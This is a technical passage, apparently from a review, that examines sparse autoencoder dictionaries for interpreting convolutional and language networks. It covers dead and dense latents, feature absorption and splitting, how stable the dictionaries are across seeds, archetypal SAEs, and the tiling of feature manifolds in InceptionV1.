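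That number would be useful because other sparse dictionaries have had many dead latents. At an expansion factor of 16, a layer with 512 channels gets 8,192 latents, and only 32 are active on each vector. The text-embedding dictionary that lost 29.4 percent of its latents was about as wide and had twice as many active. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) also found that dead latents took much longer to revive in sparser dictionaries, and that in some dictionaries they never all revived. Tying the weights may have prevented such losses in InceptionV1, but the method Bozoukov cites, from Gao and colleagues, ties them only at the start and adds the auxiliary loss.

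Synthetic tests by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also weaken the case against L1. In these tests, dead latents were not a problem for L1 dictionaries as long as the penalty increased gradually early in training. Gorton's L1 dictionaries might therefore have either few or many dead latents.

*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) reports counts of almost dead and dense latents in dictionaries trained on the patches of two vision transformers. A latent is "almost dead" if it fires on fewer than one patch in 10 million, and "dense" if it fires on more than one in 100.

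| Network | Training images | Dead | Almost dead | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | NABirds | 0 | 0 | 432 |
| DINOv3 | ImageNet | 55 | 166 | 407 |
| SigLIP 2 | NABirds | 105 | 105 | 475 |
| SigLIP 2 | ImageNet | 231 | 600 | 431 |

ImageNet produced more dead latents than the bird photographs, which *From Activation to Intervention* attributes to less thorough training on a larger dataset. DINOv3 was also among the models with the most dead latents in experiments by Simon and colleagues, which used small CIFAR-10 images and a different recipe. Results vary so much within this one family of networks that none of these counts is a safe estimate for a convolutional network.

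### From tokens to positions

The usual window of 10 million vectors means something different on a feature map. A dictionary that trains on every position uses up the window quickly in early layers, where each image supplies many vectors:

| Feature map | Vectors per image | Images in 10 million vectors | Share of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 49 | 204,000 | 16% |
| 14 × 14 | 196 | 51,000 | 4% |
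| 28 × 28 | 784 | 12,800 | 1% |
| 56 × 56 | 3,136 | 3,190 | 0.25% |
| 112 × 112 | 12,544 | 797 | 0.06% |

When each image has 112 by 112 positions, the window holds fewer images than ImageNet has classes. Having more vectors from the same image doesn't make up for this, because neighbouring positions cover overlapping parts of the image and usually contain similar things.

Suppose a latent detects an object that appears in one image in 20,000, and fires at 20 adjacent positions whenever it does. On a 28 by 28 map, it fires about 13 times per 10 million vectors on average. If it fired independently at each position, the chance of it never firing in that window would be about 3 in a million. But the window covers only about 12,800 images, and there is a 53 percent chance that none of them shows the object, in which case a working latent would be counted as dead. On a 7 by 7 map, the window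 would cover about 204,000 images, and the chance would be about 1 in 27,000.

Counting images instead of vectors would avoid most of this problem, as would sampling a few positions from each image and shuffling them, as Gorton did. With that sampling, a window of 10 million vectors includes nearly every image in ImageNet. The result still applies only to the sampled positions. If the sample is the ten longest vectors per image, a latent for plain sky could look dead but fire often on the rest.

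### Dense latents in language models

Dense latents, which fire very often, are harder to judge than dead ones because they could result from a fault in training or represent network features that are nearly always relevant. In the weather-model work, the L1 dictionaries tended to use a small set of latents on every example and underuse the others, so dead and dense latents can occur together.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested this on language models, mainly Gemma 2 2B. They call a latent dense if it fires on more than 10 percent of tokens. They took a dictionary for layer 25, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new dictionary on what was left, which had almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, dense latents appeared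 as before. The result was the same with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents.

Many dense latents come in pairs with opposite directions. Sun and colleagues score each pair by multiplying the cosine similarity of the encoder weights by that of the directions, so a perfectly opposite pair scores 1. Most latents that fire on more than 30 percent of tokens score above 0.9 with another latent. Coefficients can't be negative, so a dictionary needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. If the quantity is rarely near zero, one of the two is nearly always active.

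Some dense latents have identifiable functions. Some track a token's distance from the start of its sentence, paragraph or context. Others lie along directions that have little direct effect on the predicted word. Removing one such pair changed how spread out the model's predictions were, and the change was much smaller when the researchers froze the scaling in the final normalisation step. This is good evidence that the model uses this direction to regulate its confidence.

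The retraining test shows that dense latents come from the activations rather than from an accident of training, but it doesn't show that each one matches a single feature. Sun and colleagues point out that dense latents fire together so often that a different set of directions in the same subspace could reconstruct it equally well. They also suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features, and they could explain fewer than half of the dense latents.

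### Density on a feature map

The 10 percent threshold is poorly suited to convolutional networks. Curve neurons in mixed3b, which are among the best understood neurons in any network, fire at about 10 percent of positions. Most of these firings are weak, and only the rare strong ones are caused by clear curves. A latent that copied one of these neurons could fall above or below the threshold. A latent may fire less often than the neuron it resembles, but a high firing rate is a poor reason to discard it.

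L0 limits how many latents can be dense. The firing rates of all latents add up to L0, so with k = 32, at most 320 latents can fire on more than 10 percent of vectors. In a dictionary of 8,192 latents, the average rate is 0.4 percent, so a latent at 11 percent would fire about 28 times as often as average. A few such latents would matter little, but 200 would fill most of the 32 active slots on an average vector.

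The firing rate depends on the sample too. Suppose a latent for fur fires at 6 of the 196 positions on a 14 by 14 map, a rate of 3 percent. If three of those positions are among the ten with the longest vectors, its rate in a sample like Bozoukov's is 30 percent. Rates also differ when counted per image. A latent that fires at just one position in every image has a rate of 100 percent per image, but its rate per position is 2 percent on a 7 by 7 map and 0.1 percent on a 28 by 28 map.

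Image borders, brightness and the mean activation are plausible sources of dense latents in a convolutional network, but neither InceptionV1 paper measures any of them. Borders would be the closest match to the position latents in language models. Many convolutional layers pad their input with zeros, which gives the edge a constant signal. The outermost ring of positions is 49 percent of a 7 by 7 map, 14 percent of a 28 by 28 map and 7 percent of a 56 by 56 map, so a border detector would count as dense in late layers but not in early ones.

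Brightness could produce a pair of opposite latents, one for lighter areas and one for darker areas. Gorton found a latent for brightness gradients in conv2d1 but gives no firing rate for it. A latent for the mean activation would be the always-on kind that Simon and colleagues describe, and it should disappear if the dictionary trains on centred activations. A border or brightness latent could remain after centring, because those signals vary across positions.

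## Comparing dictionaries of different width, sparsity and random seed

Retraining a dictionary gives some evidence of whether its latents match anything in the network, which counting the live latents can't show. Researchers train the dictionary again with one setting changed, usually the width, the sparsity or the random seed, and look for each old direction in the new dictionary. A latent may persist, split into narrower ones or vanish. If it vanishes when only the seed changes, it is a weak candidate for something the network itself represents. A latent that persists may still not match anything in the network, because every run minimises the same loss and can repeat the same mistake.

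### Splitting and absorption

When a dictionary becomes wider or sparser, several narrow latents often replace a general one, which is called feature splitting. For example, a latent for dogs might be replaced by separate latents for spaniels, terriers and Dalmatians. In feature absorption, the general latent remains but stops firing on some examples of its concept. The dog latent still fires on most dogs but not on Dalmatians, because a Dalmatian latent now fires on them instead. Anyone who used the dog latent to find dogs would miss every Dalmatian, and the FVU would not reveal the error.

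Sparsity alone can produce both absorption and splitting. Suppose the network represents dogs and spots with orthogonal unit vectors p and c, and a Dalmatian's activation vector is p + c. A dog latent and a spots latent reconstruct it with coefficients of 1 each, for a total of 2. A single latent along p + c reconstructs it equally well with a coefficient of √2, or about 1.41. This lowers the L1 penalty by 0.59λ, and in a TopK dictionary it frees a slot. The dog latent then stops firing on Dalmatians, which is absorption. If every breed gets a latent like this, the dog latent never fires, and the dog feature has been split into breeds.

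Most of the early evidence comes from language models. Bricken and colleagues found that a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into latents for digits, letters and other cases in a wider dictionary. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) traced a case of absorption in a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one latent fired on female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000, its counterpart no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. They also cite Leask and colleagues, who doubled a dictionary's width and found that only a third of the larger one's latents represented new concepts.

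Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves that the objective itself forces such outcomes. With an L1 penalty and an ideal encoder, an optimal dictionary never contains a latent that fires only while another is active. The Dalmatian example shows why. Suppose spots occur only on dogs, and tilt the spots direction towards the dog direction by a small amount ε. The dog coefficient can then fall by ε, while the spots coefficient grows only slightly:

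$$\text{sum of coefficients} = (1-\varepsilon) + \sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}$$

The sum falls steadily from 2 at ε = 0 to 1.41 at ε = 1, where the dog latent switches off. If leopards in the dataset also had spots, the tilted direction would wrongly add some of the dog feature to every leopard, and this error would counteract the tilt. Features that occur independently can therefore keep their own directions, but a general feature and its special cases can't both do so. So a dictionary may split dogs into breeds even if the network has a good general representation of dogs.

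When ε is between 0 and 1, the fault is milder because the dog latent still fires on Dalmatians, only more weakly. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, call this soft absorption. Their measures include how often the general latent is active when the specific one is, and whether the two rise and fall together. For example, a strong response to a tennis racket should come with a strong response to tennis. In several kinds of SAE trained on visual data, both hard and soft absorption damaged the hierarchy.

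Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues propose as a remedy, change the loss. They order the latents and require the first m₁ to reconstruct the activation vector by themselves, then the first m₂, and so on up to the full dictionary:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \{m_1, m_2, \dots\}} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|^2$$

x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents, and the full loss also includes the usual auxiliary term. Suppose the smallest group contains the dog latent but no Dalmatian latent. On a Dalmatian, that group leaves a squared error of 1 if the dog latent fires and 2 if it doesn't. The extra error outweighs the 0.59λ that absorption would save, unless λ is large. In a synthetic test with a known tree of features, the general latents of an ordinary SAE stopped firing when their special cases appeared, while those of a Matryoshka SAE kept firing. But the Matryoshka SAE had a slightly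 higher FVU on real language-model activations.

The method can also order image features from general to specific. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) trained a Matryoshka SAE on embeddings of wildlife photographs, with groups sized to match the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families in the dataset. Latents in later groups tended to respond to more closely related species. Each embedding represents a whole image, so the result doesn't show how nesting would work on the positions of a feature map.

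### Double curves and fur boundaries in InceptionV1

Gorton describes two cases in the 5×5 branch of mixed3b in which a single neuron splits into several latents. One is mixed3b/n/359, which responds to curves in two very different orientations. Earlier researchers had labelled it a double-curve detector and thought it was probably polysemantic. In Gorton's default dictionary, the three latents with the largest weights on this neuron are a left-curve detector, a right-curve detector and a leftover latent that still responds to both.

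Gorton suspected that the leftover was a failure of the dictionary, and trained two more dictionaries with a larger sparsity penalty λ. As λ increased, the maximum activation of the double-curve latent fell and those of the two single-curve latents rose. Shrinkage can't explain the rise, since it lowers every coefficient. More likely, the stronger penalty moved the shared part of the response into the single-curve latents.

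We would expect this if the neuron is a product of superposition and the network really represents two separate curves, but absorption would also produce it. Let n be the neuron's direction, and suppose left curves produce n + a and right curves produce n + b, where n, a and b are orthogonal unit vectors. For a left curve, a shared latent along n plus a specific one along a gives a sparsity penalty of 2, while a single latent along n + a gives 1.41. Increasing the weight on this penalty favours the single latent whether or not the network uses the shared direction.

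The evidence for two features therefore comes mostly from elsewhere. Gorton's single-curve latents resemble InceptionV1's well-studied family of single-curve neurons. It is also hard to see why a network would need one feature for two such different orientations. The weights of the next layer could help settle the question. If later filters don't distinguish the two orientations, the shared latent may be a real feature, but if they combine neuron 359 with other neurons to distinguish them, it is probably an artefact.

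The other case is mixed3b/n/376, which responds to boundaries, and more strongly to those with fur on one side. The dictionary appears to divide it into a generic boundary detector, mixed3b/f/95, and a detector for fur boundaries in the same orientation. These two latents are more useful than the original neuron for telling whether the network has detected an edge or an animal. But absorption is a particular risk because they form a hierarchy, in which every fur boundary is also a boundary. The generic latent might fire on the edges of cups and cars but not on those of cats. Gorton doesn't report how often the two latents fire together, which Grandien and colleagues' measure would show.

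The case for the dictionary is clearer in an earlier layer. Previous researchers couldn't categorise the neuron conv2d1/n/44, but Gorton's dictionary splits it into latents for brightness gradients at several orientations, colour contrast and complex Gabor filters, which detect stripes. These latents have no obvious common meaning, so the split is unlikely to have destroyed a general feature.

### When a split reveals a feature

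If a network has a limited number of features, widening the dictionary should stop increasing the number of latents in use once it has found every feature. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tested this on small networks with 64 hidden neurons, trained on a task whose structure limits how many features could matter. The dictionaries ranged from half as many latents as neurons to 16 times as many. The feature count levelled off when the sparsity penalty λ was 0.1 or higher, but at 0.01 it kept growing as the dictionary split single features into spurious pieces. At 10, the penalty suppressed the features altogether.

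Such a plateau may never appear in an image network. Dorrell shows that the optimal solution for an L1 dictionary keeps splitting categories as the dictionary widens, until each distinct direction in the data has its own latent. The toy task has few distinct directions, but photographs contain curves at every angle and fur of many textures. A wider dictionary can therefore keep splitting categories that the network processes in the same way.

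Choosing a width also involves a practical trade-off. *Med-SegLens* (2026) compared expansion factors of 8, 16 and 32 in dictionaries for medical image segmentation. At 8, the latents were broad and mixed features together. At 32, they split more, and many more of them were dead. A factor of 16 gave the best compromise, but that is a judgement about usefulness and doesn't show how many features the network has.

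The best test of a split is probably still whether the resulting latents affect later layers differently. If swapping one fur-boundary latent for another at equal strength changes nothing downstream, the split probably describes the dataset better than it describes the computation.

### Class directions across widths

The final layer of a classifier provides some directions that certainly matter to the network. Each ImageNet class has a weight vector, and the network scores the class by multiplying this vector with the averaged final feature map. Fel and colleagues tested whether dictionaries contain these directions. For c classes with weight vectors vᵢ and dictionary directions dⱼ, their score is

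$$\text{score} = \frac{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_c}{c}, \qquad s_i = \text{the largest value of } v_i \cdot d_j \text{ over all latents } j$$

This score is the cosine similarity between each class direction and its closest latent, averaged over classes. A score of 1 means every class direction is in the dictionary.

The experiments varied the width from 512 to 32,000 latents and compared an ordinary TopK SAE with archetypal SAEs, which build their directions from real activation vectors. The relaxed version in the table allows small departures from this rule, up to a limit of δ = 1.

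| Latents | ConvNeXt, TopK | ConvNeXt, relaxed archetypal | ResNet-50, TopK | ResNet-50, relaxed archetypal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.168 | 0.117 | 0.230 | 0.615 |
| 2,000 | 0.167 | 0.212 | 0.306 | 0.617 |
| 8,000 | 0.168 | 0.434 | 0.330 | 0.620 |
| 32,000 | 0.168 | 0.558 | 0.313 | 0.621 |

On ConvNeXt, making the TopK dictionary more than 60 times wider did not improve the score. On ResNet-50, the score rose with width at first but peaked at 8,000 latents. Chance alone should produce a small rise. With 2,048 channels, the closest of 512 random directions would have a cosine similarity of about 0.07 to a given class direction, and the closest of 32,000 about 0.09. The TopK scores are well above chance, but the extra latents on ConvNeXt are no closer to the class directions than the latents in narrower dictionaries.

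A dictionary can capture a class fully and still score low. Suppose the class direction for "rabbit" is an equal mix of ears, face, paws and body, and the dictionary has a perfect latent for each, all at right angles. The closest latent then has a cosine similarity of only 0.5, although the four together give the class direction exactly. With n such parts, the score is 1/√n, so a score of 0.17 could mean about 35 parts per class. A dictionary with one latent per class would score higher but explain less about how the network recognises a rabbit. The score also ignores every latent that isn't the closest match to some class, which is at least 31,000 latents in a dictionary of 32,000 when there are 1,000 classes.

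A fairer test would measure how well a few latents can jointly reproduce each class direction, and would have to express the latents and class directions in the same coordinates. If training standardises each channel, the class weights need a matching adjustment. Otherwise, the cosine similarity compares vectors on different scales.

### Archetypal dictionaries

Fel and colleagues designed archetypal SAEs mainly to make dictionaries repeatable. They first group the activation vectors into 32,000 clusters with k-means, a standard clustering method, and store the cluster centres in a matrix C. The dictionary is then

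$$D = WC + \Lambda$$

Each row of W contains nonnegative weights that sum to one, so each row of WC is a weighted average of cluster centres. For example, a direction might be 70 percent one centre and 30 percent another. Λ allows a small departure from this average, up to a limit set by δ, and is zero in the strict version. These constraints are meant to stop directions from drifting into parts of activation space where the network never produces activations.

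To measure stability, the researchers pair the latents of two dictionaries one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest total cosine similarity:

$$\text{Stability}(D, D') = \max_{\pi}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \langle d_i,\, d'_{\pi(i)}\rangle$$

Here n is the number of latents and π is the pairing. On DINOv2, across four runs, stability was 0.54 for TopK, 0.71 for the L1 penalty and 0.93 for the relaxed archetypal SAE. Fel and colleagues interpret a value near 0.5 to mean that roughly half the concepts reappear when the seed changes. But the average would also be 0.5 if every latent were paired with one 60 degrees away, so the distribution of similarities matters as much as the mean.

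Exact figures for convolutional networks are missing. Fel and colleagues plot stability for four of the five models they study, and only three of the five are transformers, so at least one plotted model must be convolutional. Across the plots, they report that ordinary SAEs vary more between runs than the older factorisation methods do.

A later reply, *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026), undermines the explanation for the archetypal result. It points out that every archetypal run starts from the same cluster centres, so the dictionaries are identical before training, whereas ordinary SAEs start from different random directions. The paper repeats the comparison on DINOv2 patches from rabbit photographs and on the small language model Pythia-160m. Distance here is one minus the stability score, so a lower distance means greater stability.

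| Dictionary | DINOv2 distance | DINOv2 explained variance | Pythia distance | Pythia explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 57.3% | 0.200 | 93.7% |
| Archetypal, k-means start | 0.243 | 54.2% | 0.170 | 75.8% |
| TopK, k-means start | 0.068 | 57.0% | 0.112 | 91.4% |

An ordinary TopK SAE initialized with k-means was more stable than the archetypal SAE in both cases and reconstructed the activations better. When Brzozowski and Chung trained archetypal dictionaries on Pythia from different random starts, the distance between runs fell from about 0.88 to 0.35. It fell to 0.17 for TopK dictionaries, so the archetypal constraint seems to have slowed convergence.

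Brzozowski and Chung also found that cosine similarity overstates stability when activations have a large mean, because every cluster centre then points partly in the same direction. For DINOv2, the average similarity between centres was 0.298 before they subtracted the mean and about zero afterwards. Fel and colleagues' paper describes standardising the activations, which would avoid this, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code. The problem could easily arise in ResNet-50, whose final feature map comes after a ReLU and so has no negative values. The cosine similarity between two cluster centres therefore can't be negative.

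The reply covers one image class and one language-model layer, with no convolutional network, and it doesn't dispute the class-direction scores. But k-means initialization might explain part of those scores too. The average activation vector for a class often points roughly along the classifier's weights for that class, and cluster centres are averages of similar vectors. On ResNet-50, the strict archetypal dictionary scored 0.592 with 512 latents, fewer than the number of classes. Initializing a TopK SAE the same way would show how much of the gap comes from the constraint itself.

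Archetypal SAEs also did much better than TopK SAEs on synthetic mixtures. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects, such as gems or birds, drawn from sets of 9 to 20. They then trained dictionaries with exactly one latent per object in the set on the network's averaged activations. For each object, they chose the latent and threshold that best predicted whether it was present. On ResNet-50, average accuracy over 12 datasets was 0.815 for TopK, 0.963 for the strict archetypal SAE and 0.960 for the relaxed version.

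The TopK result is weaker than it appears because, with four different objects per collage, always answering "absent" is right 56 percent of the time for a set of 9 and 80 percent for a set of 20. The archetypal dictionaries therefore have a large advantage, but the test is narrow, with at most 20 latents per dictionary and no spatial detail.

### What changes with the seed

Large studies of language models now show more clearly which latents depend on the seed. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries on the same GPT-2 activations. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if that run had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs. About 52 percent of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95 percent of runs, and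 about 10 percent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 percent.

The unstable latents fired less than half as often as the stable ones. Removing them also had a much smaller effect on the reconstruction and the model's predictions, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to roughly compensate for the difference in firing rates. But together the unstable latents occupied a region of activation space that had relatively few dimensions and was similar from run to run, so they weren't just noise. In a synthetic test, 80 features had unrestricted directions and 20 shared a two-dimensional plane. The dictionaries recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but divided up the plane differently each time.

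Something similar seems plausible for a convolutional layer. If 20 curve or texture features share a few dimensions, two runs could cover the same space with different latents. Comparing the spaces that groups of latents span would then be more informative than comparing latents one by one.

The sparsity method also affects stability. In the GPT-2 experiments, 0.3 percent of latents were unstable in an L1 dictionary with an L0 of 62, compared with 9.8 percent in a TopK dictionary with k = 64. However, the L1 dictionary explained less of the variance (83.3 percent, compared with 89.2 percent). L1 was also more stable in the DINOv2 experiments. Earlier language-model studies disagree about which method is more stable, and Brzozowski and Chung note that different rates of dead latents may partly explain this. The GPT-2 and DINOv2 results give some reason to expect Gorton's L1 dictionaries to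 be fairly repeatable, but Gorton reports no comparison between seeds.

TopK dictionaries become less repeatable when more latents are allowed to fire. In the GPT-2 experiments, the share of unstable latents rose from 5.3 percent at k = 32 to 11.8 percent at k = 80. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that stability stayed near zero at k = 256 however long training lasted. A larger k that lowers FVU may therefore also make latents harder to reproduce.

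Training on more data helps, but reconstruction error is a poor guide to how much is enough. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries trained on small samples with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million activation vectors from the language model Gemma 2 2B (*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*). With 5 million vectors, a dictionary's reconstruction was close to the reference's, but only 2.2 percent of its latents closely matched a latent in the reference. With 50 million vectors, 28.9 percent did.

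When Ghosh and colleagues chose vectors to be as different from one another as possible, the sample shifted towards large activations. The resulting latents were often easier to describe in words, but reconstruction got worse. Both InceptionV1 studies also favour large activations, which may have helped them find clear examples but made their results less complete.

A constraint during training can also improve stability. In *Aligned Training* (2026), Brzozowski and Chung fix the inner product of each latent's encoder weights and its direction at one. On Gemma 2 2B, this made dictionaries from different seeds more alike for both ReLU and TopK encoders.

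For a network with only one published dictionary, some of this information may be available without retraining. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* uses six statistics from a single run to predict which latents will reappear. Given one stable and one unstable latent, its method ranks the stable one higher about 87 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for firing rate alone. The method would need to be tested on a convolutional network before being relied on there.

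If latents vary between runs, another dictionary would find some of the features that one dictionary misses. If a feature gets its own latent in a quarter of runs, a single dictionary will probably lack it, but there is a 76 percent chance that at least one of five will have it. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates and kept those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, the new dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and had more stable latents. However, this selection discards latents that rarely appear, so a search for missing features would need the whole pool.

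Pooling latents from several runs can't recover every feature. If unstable latents are different ways of dividing the same region, more runs add directions but not features. A general feature that the sparsity penalty always splits, like the dog latent, could also be missing from every run, and recovering it would require a different objective, such as the Matryoshka loss.

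## Theory and toy experiments on continuous families of features

A dictionary can split dogs into only so many breeds, but it can always add a latent for a curve orientation between two existing ones. Features that vary continuously, as orientation does, form a feature manifold, a curved surface in activation space on which each point represents one value. Such manifolds could use up a large share of a dictionary's latents and leave few for other features.

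### Curves at every angle

The mixed3b layer of InceptionV1 has ten well-studied curve neurons. Each responds most strongly to curves at one orientation. As the curve rotates, that response fades and the response of the neuron tuned to the next orientation grows. Together they cover most orientations, with a few gaps. When Gorton tested dictionary latents on synthetic curves of many orientations and radii, some closely matched the known neurons and others responded to orientations in the gaps. These additional latents suggest that the network has more curve features than curve neurons. However, the number of curve latents could depend on the dictionary as much as on the network, because a wider dictionary might fill finer gaps in the same way.

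A circle is the simplest model of a continuous family of features. Suppose a curve at angle θ produces the activation vector u cos θ + v sin θ, where u and v are orthogonal unit vectors. As θ goes through a full turn, the vector traces a circle. Four latents with directions u, −u, v and −v can reconstruct every point on the circle exactly, with at most two active at a time.

A dictionary can also place n directions evenly around the circle and activate only the nearest one, which is at most π/n away. If the angle between the vector and this direction is φ, the best coefficient is cos φ and the squared error is sin² φ. The worst squared error is therefore

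$$\sin^2\left(\frac{\pi}{n}\right)$$

| Latents | Worst squared error, one active | FVU, one active | Average sum of coefficients, exact reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 0.146 | 0.050 | 1.05 |
| 24 | 0.017 | 0.006 | 1.006 |

With one active latent, doubling the number of latents cuts the error to roughly a quarter. In the last column, two neighbouring latents can be active, which is enough for an ideal encoder to reconstruct every point exactly. Extra latents can't improve the reconstruction then, but they still reduce the L1 penalty, because each point lies closer to one of the directions. The L1 penalty therefore favours covering the circle with many narrow latents, or "tiling" it, even when four would be enough.

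Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained L1 dictionaries on this circle and found that the latents tiled it. The total loss fell slightly as latents were added, and levelled off only after dozens. On larger manifolds, the loss can keep falling for far more latents. On an m-dimensional manifold, the spacing between n evenly placed directions shrinks as n^(−1/m), so the squared error with one active latent falls only as n^(−2/m). Doubling the number of latents quarters the error when m = 1, but reduces it by only about a fifth when m = 6.

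### The allocation model

A well-trained dictionary will tile a common manifold if doing so reduces the loss more than adding a latent for a rare feature does. To work out when this happens, Michaud and colleagues adapt Brill's 2024 model of neural network scaling. The adapted model divides a fixed number of latents, N, among the features.

The model assumes that each activation vector is a sum of a few features, and that feature i is active on a small fraction p_i of vectors. It also makes three assumptions about the dictionary and the network. Each latent fires for only one feature, its direction lies in the subspace which that feature occupies, and the subspaces of different features are orthogonal. The squared error then splits into one term per active feature, by Pythagoras's theorem, and so does the sparsity penalty. If feature i gets n_i latents and its best achievable loss with that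 many is L_i(n_i), the expected loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

Suppose first that every feature is either present at a fixed strength or absent. Its loss is 1 without a latent and λ with one, and more latents don't help. The best dictionary then gives one latent to each of the N most common features, so every additional latent finds a new feature. If the frequencies fall as a power of rank,

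$$p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$$

the part of the loss that more latents could remove falls as N^(−α).

For manifolds, the model replaces the single drop in loss with a gradual one, L_i(n_i) = n_i^(−β). A small β means that the loss on each manifold keeps falling slowly as it gets more latents. At the best allocation, one more latent must reduce the total loss equally wherever it goes. Differentiating the loss gives

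$$\beta\,p_i\,n_i^{-(1+\beta)} = \text{constant}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n_i = \kappa\,i^{-\gamma}, \quad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}$$

Here κ is the number of latents that the most common feature gets. The dictionary learns features only up to the rank D where n_i falls to about 1, so D = κ^(1/γ).

What happens next depends on whether β is smaller than α. If it is, γ is greater than 1, and the sum of i^(−γ) approaches a constant however many terms it has. The total N is κ times that sum, so κ grows in proportion to N, and

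$$D \propto N^{1/\gamma} = N^{\frac{1+\beta}{1+\alpha}}$$

Because the exponent is below 1, the fraction of latents that find new features shrinks towards zero as the dictionary widens. The loss falls as N^(−β), mostly because latents tile common manifolds more finely. If β is larger than α, γ is less than 1 and the sum grows as D^(1−γ). N is then proportional to κD^(1−γ), which is proportional to D because κ = D^γ. The number of features found therefore grows in proportion to the width, as it does without manifolds.

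With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 1.05/1.5 = 0.7, so a dictionary with a million latents would find about 16,000 features, up to a constant. Including the constant lowers the estimate to about 7,500, and the most common feature alone takes up about a third of the latents. A dictionary ten times wider would find only about five times as many features.

A single manifold can cause the problem. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case with α = 0.5 in which only the most common feature was a manifold and every other feature needed one latent. When β was much smaller than α, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents were all used to represent the manifold.

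Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are strong. Feature absorption breaks the first assumption, since a Dalmatian latent fires for a combination of features. The orthogonality assumption conflicts with superposition. The 480 channels of mixed3b allow at most 480 mutually orthogonal directions, so a dictionary of thousands of latents would be unnecessary for a network that fitted the model exactly. The model is more useful for showing what the loss rewards than for predicting how many features a real dictionary misses.

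### Which regime applies

Neither exponent is known for a real network. Michaud and colleagues estimated β by training dictionaries on hollow spheres, where every point has the same length. The loss fell gradually, and for the higher-dimensional spheres it was still falling at 10,000 latents. For spheres of dimension six to eight, β was about 0.05.

To estimate α, Michaud and colleagues ranked the latents of dictionaries from Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 language models, by how often they fire. On logarithmic axes, firing frequency fell with rank at slopes between −0.57 and −0.74. They take this to suggest an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But in their model the slope is −(1 + α), so slopes this shallow would make α negative and put the dictionaries in the harmless regime. Neither reading is reliable, because latents don't correspond one to one with features. Tiling can also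 flatten the slope, since it divides a common feature's firing among many latents. Michaud and colleagues also make a guess, which they call highly speculative, that α is between 0.07 and 0.34, based on how language models improve with size. They give no estimate for image networks.

The best evidence against the worry comes from toy data in which features also vary in intensity. When vector lengths ranged from 0.5 to 2, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension for both L1 and JumpReLU dictionaries. The dictionaries had probably learned one latent for each direction along each axis, as in the four-latent solution for the circle.

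The encoder's threshold is a likely reason these dictionaries don't tile the ring of angles. A latent that responds only to a narrow range of angles needs a negative bias, which also keeps it off when the input is weak. Suppose the bias switches a latent off beyond 45 degrees when the vector has length 2. At length 0.5, the latent stays off at every angle, so a ring of such latents would miss weak curves entirely. A TopK encoder ranks the latents instead of applying a fixed threshold. When only one feature is present and the encoder has no bias, the ranking is the same at every intensity, so TopK dictionaries might tile where the others don't, but the toy experiments didn't include them.

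Intensity probably varies in InceptionV1, since most of a curve neuron's responses are weak and few are strong. Some of this variation comes from imperfect or rotated curves, but curve activations are still unlikely to lie on a thin circle. The toy experiments suggest that an L1 dictionary for this layer would not keep adding latents indefinitely to tile the curve features.

### Near-identical directions in InceptionV1

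Michaud and colleagues also looked for signs of tiling in real dictionaries. If many latents tile one small manifold, each should have a neighbour that points in almost the same direction. For n latents spaced evenly around a circle, neighbouring directions have a cosine similarity of cos(2π/n), which is 0.71 for 8 latents and 0.97 for 24. The test can therefore detect fine tiling but would miss coarse tiling.

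Michaud and colleagues trained an L1 dictionary of 7,680 latents on all 480 channels of mixed3b, an expansion factor of 16. A substantial fraction of its latents had a nearest neighbour with very high cosine similarity. In Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, nearest neighbours were more similar than random directions would be, but few were nearly identical. Some of these dictionaries had between 10 and 100 latents whose similarity to their nearest neighbour was above 0.97. In the one dictionary they examined closely, the nearest neighbour of each of these latents was dead across more than 250 million tokens, so the pairs weren't dividing a manifold between them. Many of the live latents responded to single digits or letters. They wonder whether these latents began to tile a manifold during training, and one of each pair later died.

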